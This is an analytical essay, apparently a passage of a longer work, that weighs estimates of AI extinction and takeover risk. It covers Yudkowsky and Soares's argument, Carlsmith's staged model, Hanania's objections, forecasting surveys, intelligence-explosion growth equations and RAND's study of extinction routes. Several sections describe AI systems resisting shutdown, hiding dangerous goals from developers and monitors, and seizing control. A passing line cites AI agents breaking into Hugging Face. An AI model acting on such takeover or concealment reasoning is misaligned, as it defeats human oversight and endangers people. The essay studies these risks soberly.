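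Even so, the book's claim is much stronger than the evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review* defends such confidence by comparing it to a lottery, where someone who has no idea which number will come up can still be sure of losing. The comparison would hold if training drew a goal at random from all possible goals, but developers choose the data, look at the results and try again. Christiano, who thinks a takeover quite likely, prefers a comparison with selective breeding. He thinks that if the cleverest of the friendly individuals kept running the breeding programme with care, it might not fail until abilities were far beyond those of present-day humans. The evidence supports the claim that training does not guarantee the intended goal, but not the claim that the chance of success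 is as low as in a lottery.

### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues object mainly to the book's method. Nearly every chapter either opens with a parable or consists of one, and a third of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 on an imaginary company, and cites almost no experiments. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, though they don't ask for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares instead declare every new observation compatible with the theory after the fact. They write that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

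In reply, Yudkowsky has said that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Other defenders argue that both sides have the same problem, because if optimists and pessimists both expect AI to be useful and mostly well-behaved until it could take over, neither side has made a prediction that could prove it wrong before then.

A small calculation shows why everyday good behaviour settles so little. Suppose that a chatbot would behave well in ordinary use with 99% probability if training had made it truly friendly, and with 90% probability if training had only made it act that way. Someone who began at even odds and then saw it behave well should raise the probability of true friendliness to

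0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

The supplement makes one testable prediction, which is that strange and high-pressure conditions will expose the difference between how developers want a system to behave and how it actually behaves. If experiments showed that newer models had stopped behaving oddly under such conditions, the theory should lose credibility. Yudkowsky and Soares would be more persuasive if they said in advance how good the results would have to be to count against it. But a lack of test results is not evidence that the theory is false.

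### From having a goal to taking control

Some people reject the argument at an earlier step, by denying that a machine can want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this his main argument in a debate with Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes his earlier objections as bottom-layer arguments, the kind that come to mind first and have well-known answers, though he remains undecided about the risk itself. The answer to this objection is that the argument doesn't depend on machines having feelings. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd points out that a chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make a win more likely.

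Todd's version of the third premise is a moderate form of Russell's argument that a machine would resist being switched off. If developers train a system to excel at long-term goals, it will probably learn to protect itself as a side effect, even if the goals are good, such as making scientific discoveries. Krakovna adds that a system with any goal could always use more data centres.

Grace accepts that such reasons exist but questions how strong they are. Ruling the universe might well help her find romance, for example, but taking it over would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. It would be a terrible plan for nearly every human goal. An AI might find it easier than she would, but it would have to be enormously easier before it became the best way to increase Amazon's market share. A goal's time horizon also matters. Someone trying to win a timed chess game has no reason to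 stop and accumulate resources for playing better chess later, and businesses rarely plan a hundred years ahead. So an AI trained for ordinary commercial work might never acquire a goal that made taking over worthwhile.

Another objection draws on game theory and biology. Agents with conflicting goals often trade or avoid each other, even when one could destroy the other. Humans could wipe out bees but benefit from pollination. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and almost everyone ignores plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to eliminate a rival, but also easier to avoid one or find something worth trading. We therefore can't tell from ability alone which an AI would choose, and if this argument is right, catastrophe should be no more common between AI and people than it has been between other species.

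This is a good objection to the assumption that a powerful AI would attack because it could, but it does less to show that people would be safe. Humans have mostly destroyed species that were in the way of something else, and people who make the objection concede that rainforest animals have suffered from this kind of indifference. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die in the same way. An AI that needed most of the world's electricity could not avoid people as a swimmer avoids a jellyfish, and trade works only while people can offer something the AI could not make more cheaply itself. Counting peaceful pairs of species doesn't give a probability either, for the same reason that listing harmless outcomes did not.

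Coexistence may also not be safe. Some people who raise the objection accept that an AI might domesticate humanity, and argue that this could be pleasant, as life with humans has been for some cats. Humanity would survive but irreversibly lose control. The argument from trade and avoidance therefore lowers the probability of extinction more than the probability of a takeover.

### Getting only one attempt

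With most technologies, engineers learn what is dangerous from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method fails for superintelligence. They argue that an AI is too weak to resist correction until a certain point, after which it could win any conflict. Developers therefore have to devise safety methods while the AI is weak, but those methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try", even though they have never been tried on an AI able to defeat its developers.

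Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle range, where people can observe them resisting control in some circumstances and correct the problem. Microsoft is in the middle range, since nobody could easily shut it down, but it could not wipe out humanity. OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and no single breakthrough explains this. The company released each version, found problems and fixed them.

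Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy. If people tried to enslave a brood of young dragons, they argue, it would make little difference how slowly the dragons grew, because once fully grown they would act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons develop, because there are none. But the argument doesn't depend on the analogy. Correcting visible failures helps only if the dangerous tendencies cause visible failures. A system that would take control if it could may behave well while it can't, and developers would then learn nothing about that tendency from each round of correction.

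The objection is still serious. A system with a dangerous goal would have to hide it through every intermediate stage, including stages when it was not very good at hiding things. People could learn a lot from its failures to hide the goal if they had time to study them. Krakovna worries that they would not. Governments and universities respond slowly, and she doubts they could keep up even if a system took months or years to go from ordinary to superhuman. How sharp the gap is in practice depends largely on how fast AI improves.

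### AI that speeds up AI research

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues ask whether AI that does AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, which they define as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years.

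The mechanism is a loop. Better AI systems do more research, the research produces better systems, and those do more research still. Several things slow the loop down, the most studied being that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

in which A is the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra labour is more productive. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is then A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

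The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages behind them are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so every time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

and by then AI is progressing more than ten times as fast as it is now. A year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

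This calculation assumes that AI already does all AI research and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are uncertain. The 90% ranges for two of the three values of r extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. If r is below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, by 15% when λ = 0.8 and β = 1. The estimates of r could be too high because the data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, or too low because the data omit improvements made after a model's initial training. Researchers have tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few percent a year.

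The equation leaves out other obstacles. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and if experiments need to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the calculation would take about two weeks, so developers would have to keep improving existing models without training each one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. Progress must also stop eventually, because computation has physical limits.

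They conclude that there is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the evidence so far. They say that productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold but are probably getting close. Individual forecasters go further. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November forecast by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

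An intelligence explosion would make the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe more abrupt. Developers might pass through all of Barnett and colleagues' intermediate stages but have only a few weeks to learn from each. It would also make the training problem worse, because people would do less of the research and lose the opportunity and expertise to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. However, AI might also speed up safety research, and systems might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they were superhuman at everything, which would give people more time.

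The paper gives no probability for loss of control. It calls extinction a possible extreme outcome and bases its case for urgent preparation on the size of the stakes. It therefore supports the moderate argument more than the strong one. The moderate argument also doesn't depend on the paper, since Krakovna would expect a serious risk even if an intelligence explosion were impossible.

### Which premises carry the probability

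The premises work together, so one can multiply their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. (Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has put numbers on a similar chain.) Suppose two people agree that there is a 90% chance that companies will build systems more capable than people. One of them gives 90% to each of the other three premises as well, and gets

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

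In the other, each of those three has only a 10% chance, which most people would call sceptical, and the overall chance is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. To get one in a million, a sceptic would have to put each of the three at about 1%. These are chances of an irreversible loss of control, and extinction would be less likely.

The premise about building such systems no longer explains much of the disagreement. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company and do not predict that the technology will fail. It is also hard to deny that a system with a long-term goal has some reason to stay switched on. Most of the difference between high and low estimates comes from disagreement about how far a system's goals will be from the intended ones, whether the system would gain more than it lost by taking control, and how much warning people would get.

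Evidence could do the most to settle the last of these. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A few years of this data would narrow the range for r and show whether computing power is a bottleneck. If r turned out to be well below 1, people would probably have longer to study the intermediate systems, and the claim that they get only one attempt would be much weaker.

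Researchers can also investigate models' goals by putting them in unfamiliar situations and trying to read their internal workings. Good results over several generations of models would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, especially if the later models had real opportunities to escape correction and did not take them. It is harder to measure how attractive a takeover would be, because that depends on the abilities of systems that nobody has built. Experiments on a system that people can still switch off also cannot show directly what it would do if people could no longer switch it off.

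## Estimates from staged models and expert surveys

A staged model estimates a risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that must all occur. Anyone who builds one must state which steps they doubt. A survey collects direct guesses from many people, which shows how much they agree but seldom why.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) built the staged model that most later ones copy. Then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he asked how likely AI systems with unintended goals are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

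Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Sets of narrow, specialised systems may do the same work |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work, and tests may catch the rest |
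| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | The world may respond after the first trillion dollars |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI might turn out to be a good one |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

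Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, though people could survive it. The first five steps of his model alone give a 5.4% probability of an irreversible loss of control by 2070. The model does not estimate the probability of extinction. It also excludes misuse, so it estimates the risk from accidents.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision. Using low and high values for every step gave him totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central guess moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

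Six-step models are very sensitive to how confident a person is about a typical step:

- 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%
- 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%
- 0.1⁶ = one in a million

For six equally likely steps to make the outcome astronomically unlikely (one in a million), each must have only a 10% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. Hardly anyone is that doubtful about whether companies would want to build such systems. A sceptic who accepts Carlsmith's first two figures and his last would have to put the other three at about 1.3% each.

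### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The multiplication works only if each probability really does take the earlier steps into account. Suppose that safe AI is either easy or hard to build, with even odds. If it is hard, each of the six steps has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers any one step in isolation will correctly say 50%, and six such answers multiply to 1.6%. But the true probability is

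½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

which is 17 times as high. The forecaster went wrong by giving 50% to the later steps. Once the first step has happened, the chance that safe AI is hard to build rises to 90%, so the second step has an 82% chance. Carlsmith warns that people find it difficult to imagine learning that the earlier steps came true, and so tend to treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

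A product also covers only one route to the outcome. Somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacked one of Carlsmith's three properties might still seek power. He therefore regards his product as a lower bound for this type of catastrophe, though he would add only a percentage point or two for other routes before 2070. He says he would be a lot less worried if one of his premises were false.

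The final estimate also depends on how the argument is divided into steps. In principle, splitting a step into smaller ones should not change the result. Carlsmith's fifth step, at 40%, could become three steps at 74% each, since 0.74³ ≈ 0.4. But people hesitate to give high probabilities to speculative claims. If they gave each smaller step 60%, the combined probability would be 22%, and the final estimate would fall by almost half without any new information. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Leaving out a necessary step has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high, because it treats that step as certain.

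Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument in three steps, and again got about 5%. He more or less admits that the check is weak, because he had become used to his six original probabilities and deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

### Hanania's ten weak objections

The essayist Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, turns the staged model around. For catastrophe to happen, he argues, every objection to it has to be false, while sceptics need to be right about only one. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is

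1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Hanania then lists eight actual objections, with odds he says he made up. He gives a 35% chance that AI research will stall indefinitely, 30% that it will be fairly trivial to make AI do what people want, and 10% that a very clever AI will simply be benevolent. Together the eight leave a 12% chance of catastrophe.

This calculation has the same faults as a careless staged model. The objections overlap, as Hanania acknowledges. One is that AI will seek power only if somebody programs it to, which is arguably a special case of the objection that the problem is trivial. Another two are doubts about how much intelligence achieves. Merging each pair and keeping the higher figure leaves six objections and raises the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 22%.

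The formula also requires each objection to be enough on its own to prevent a catastrophe, but some could be true without preventing one. For example, Hanania suggests that AI systems might keep one another in check, but he concedes that such a balance could create dangers for people.

Selective listing is the most serious problem. A reader commented on the essay that one could equally list many ways AI might kill everyone. Ten of those at 20% each would give an 89% chance of disaster by the same formula. Survival and disaster can't both have a probability of 89%, so at least one list must be misleading.

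Hanania is right that people who answer sceptical arguments one at a time can underrate their combined weight. But his own estimate of the risk is 12%, which isn't tiny. To get from certainty to one in a million, he would need 62 independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being right and each decisive if right. He also cuts the 12% to 4% by allowing for the chance that nothing can be done about the danger, technically or politically, but the 4% is his probability of a catastrophe that people could have prevented, and his probability of any catastrophe is still 12%.

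### Uncertainty about the inputs

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, his entry for a contest on AI forecasts, the health economist Alex Bates looked for models that gave a probability for every step. He found eleven, which were Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it that kept its structure. He then asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for their own probabilities, assuming that somebody builds AI with general human-level abilities. He added a step to exclude deliberate misuse, although Carlsmith's model already excluded it.

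The average answers for the six steps were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, and their product is about 19%. But respondents disagreed enormously. Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no aliens. It involves drawing a value for each step from the range of plausible values, multiplying the draws, and repeating this many times, instead of multiplying averages. A single low draw makes the whole product low, so low results are common. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%, and gives 1.6% as his best single figure.

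A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with even odds and independently of the others. If three are at 10%, the risk is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.07%, and it is that low or lower in roughly two thirds of cases. But the average over all cases is 1.6%, more than twenty times as high. About half of that average comes from the one case in 64 where every step is at 90% and the risk is 53%.

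If the draws for different steps are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, which is about 19%. Bates's 1.6% must therefore be another kind of average, one that gives low results far more weight, as the geometric mean did in Freitas-Groff's table. People who can't tell whether they live in a high-risk or a low-risk world should act on the ordinary average. They can use Bates's result to see how much they could gain by finding out. He wants more research on questions whose answers would help show which world we live in, above all whether it will be easy to give AI the intended goals.

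Bates's result also depends on the steps being independent. If whatever makes one step likely also makes the others likely, as in the example of safe AI being easy or hard to build, the product of the probabilities is high more often, which raises the average. Bates says his conclusions hold only if catastrophe is a series of coin tosses that must all come up heads. Even then, he doesn't call the risk negligible. He writes that he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6% chance of death.

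### How humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to go right. They divide the ways in which humanity could survive into four:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

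They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, a common model in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. To estimate the chance of disaster, they estimate how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply those probabilities.

Like Hanania, the three philosophers need only one reason for survival to hold, but they avoid his worst mistakes. Together, their four layers cover nearly all the possibilities, and the estimate for each layer assumes the previous layers have failed. If each layer has an even chance of holding, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each is 90% reliable, the probability is one in 10,000. An estimate of one in a million requires about 97% confidence in every layer. Many people doubt that science will stall or that the world will agree on a ban. Someone who gives those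 two layers only a 10% chance each would need about 99.9% confidence in each of the other two to reach the same figure.

Cappelen and colleagues don't think such confidence is reasonable. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, the period they consider, and every country would be tempted to break it. The goals of powerful AI systems may conflict with ours because resources are scarce and because people plan to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more capable, but people can make it only so reliable. The layers may also fail together. An AI that hid its goals well could get past both the developers who trained it and the people meant to detect it later.

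Their result isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful human choice as disaster, but not a future in which AI rules and leaves people free to run their private lives. They also include misuse by terrorists, and their estimate covers thousands of years, over which even a small yearly risk adds up.

They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Hanania places it on those who predict catastrophe, because he thinks theirs is the elaborate story. Cappelen and colleagues reply that survival also needs an explanation, which sceptics rarely give. This seems right for anyone who states a very low probability of catastrophe, because that requires confidence in at least one specific way of surviving.

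### The surveys

From June to October 2022, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament forecast dozens of risks and earned money for persuading one another. The median forecasts for extinction by AI were 3% for experts and 0.4% for superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts from all fields and 1% for superforecasters.

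Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. Seven participants put the risk at exactly zero, and about one in twenty of the rest gave roughly one in a million or less. So some serious forecasters think extinction by AI is astronomically unlikely, but they are a small minority even in a group chosen for accuracy. Few people changed their minds during the tournament.

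The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, much of the disagreement came from general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

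The largest survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who doubts that most AI systems would gain much by taking over, has led it four times. Respondents estimate how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a comparably lasting and severe way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. For this question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.

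AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania gives the lower quartile as 1% and concludes that outsiders cannot defer to the experts, because the experts do not agree on anything.

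The question behind these figures combines extinction with disempowerment, doesn't separate accident from misuse, and sets no deadline, so the figures are not estimates of accidental extinction. Wording also has a large effect on such answers. In another part of the same survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent.

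The low response rate is a common criticism, and worried researchers may have been keener to reply. In the extreme case where everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, only about 4% of those invited would hold the view that 51% of respondents expressed. The low response rate matters less when testing the claim that runaway AI is astronomically unlikely, because the median for everyone invited could be one in a million only if more than half of the people who didn't answer believed the chance was that low. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

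Other critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that people have underestimated how robust the survey is because they misunderstood its method.

Who answers can matter even more than the wording. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 2023 mean. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI's existential risk.

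Agreement between respondents is also weak evidence if they all got their number from the same place. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median, but the models had probably absorbed earlier expert polls during training, and human respondents may have read those polls too.

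### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

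| Catastrophe occurs by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts therefore think the risk depends on what AI can do. They estimate that rapid progress makes the risk by 2100 five times as high, and the risk by 2030 more than twelve times as high. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI. These answers aren't directly comparable with those from the 2022 tournament, where experts gave 12% by 2100 without any scenario, because the panel and the question have both changed.

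Smaller disasters are much more likely in these forecasts. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The paper's definition of "catastrophic" included $100 billion in losses as well as a million deaths, so the finding has little bearing on extinction.

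A low forecast may also assume that governments will intervene. The institute's panel gave even odds that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. One of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimistic forecasters are counting on this kind of regulation. If so, using their low estimates to argue against regulation would be a mistake.

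### Named estimates from autumn 2026

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several well-known researchers gave their own estimates of the chance of human extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on giving AI the intended goals. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate comes from the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects others, including one by Marcus Williams of OpenAI that Klainerman had only from a news report.

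| Who | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Ten years | None stated | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | None stated | None stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

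Williams's figure looks the most extreme, but it assumes no regulation or slowdown. For someone who accepted it but thought regulation or a slowdown was 80% likely, the remaining cases would add only 14 percentage points to the overall risk. Christiano gave no number and described a different outcome. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

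These people are not a representative sample. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in interviews filmed by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented. Palisade acknowledges both points. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Insiders may know things the public doesn't, but nobody can tell from a percentage whether they do. Hinton himself said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

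Explicit estimates of a very low risk are rare. Grilo posted his estimate of one in ten million as a comment on *AI might kill everyone*, an essay whose author puts the risk at a few percent.

In October 2026, the mathematician Gowers set out to form his own view. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He still thought the stakes justified the effort. He calculated that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. But he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

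Gowers says he hadn't looked into the question earlier because he was afraid of the moral obligations he might discover. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it. Hanania similarly admits that he disliked the thought of giving up his usual subjects for a narrow technical problem. Carlsmith, by contrast, notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who worry about it. People can therefore underestimate the risk because they avoid the subject, or overestimate it because the people around them are worried.

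### Whether the forecasters know anything special

Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss every reference class in their 2024 essay. They argue that without one, or a tested theory, a probability is only a feeling expressed as a number. They read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might have offered. One explanation was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They think the forecasters had no knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than other people's.

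They use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions does not solve this. One forecaster knows the exact probability of every event. A second knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below 1%, and the second forecaster loses very little on those. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. Under another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

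They also see reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to choose a higher number. Later forecasters may also move their estimates towards previously published medians.

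The thought experiment is convincing, and it means that no forecaster's record can show whether 1% or one in a million is closer to the truth. That applies to Grilo as much as to the superforecasters. The reasons for inflation are plausible too, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure its size. A habit of never going below 1% would explain many small answers, but not why half of the AI researchers said 10% or more.

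Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. He agrees that his numbers are unstable and subjective, but he prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk", which people can agree on while meaning very different things. He adds that our actions often amount to unstated bets about the future. A government that leaves AI alone is betting that the risk is small or that it can do little to reduce it. These are good reasons to state a number, but they give no reason to believe that the number is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts in public policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise or to guide private decisions.

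### How far the lowest medians are from one in a million

Several low estimates are far above the astronomical range. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 0.38%, and even if misuse accounted for nine tenths of that, accidental extinction would have a probability of 380 in a million. The sceptical group's estimate for existential catastrophe is 0.12%, or 1,200 in a million. The 2026 panel's lowest figure, 0.08%, is for a lesser catastrophe but covers less than five years of slow progress.

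All these people could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Anyone who says so, however, needs to be very sure of it. Suppose a person's own reasoning puts extinction by AI at one in a million, but they allow a 1% chance that the superforecasters' median is right. Their overall estimate should then be

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.0038 ≈ 39 in a million,

or about one in 26,000. For the superforecasters' median to contribute less than one in a million to the total, the chance that it is right would have to be below one in 3,800.

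## Physical limits on a runaway system

Physical limits might justify the extra confidence needed for a one-in-a-million estimate. Any program, however clever, runs on chips that somebody has to make, power and repair, and it can kill only the people it can reach. If one of these limits were firm enough, a sceptic would not need to know what goals future AI systems will have.

None of these physical limits prevents boundary violations. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used data centres, electricity and networks that people had already built. The limits therefore matter only for an irreversible loss of control and for extinction, and a limit on one may not affect the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces a separate chain of events for each. For extinction, a failure has to spread around the world, people have to fail to stop it, and every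 surviving group has to die out. Permanent disempowerment can happen without any disaster, through passive loss of control, and people could still be alive and prosperous at the end.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. The collapse of society alone does not count as success. The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

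Researchers have looked at nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

Vermeer and his colleagues considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.99994% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000.

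Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. An AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable if it could get enough of these gases produced without international monitors noticing.

The hypothesis therefore held for nuclear war but not clearly for the other two threats. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and he gives no probability. He lists four things an AI would need:

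- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
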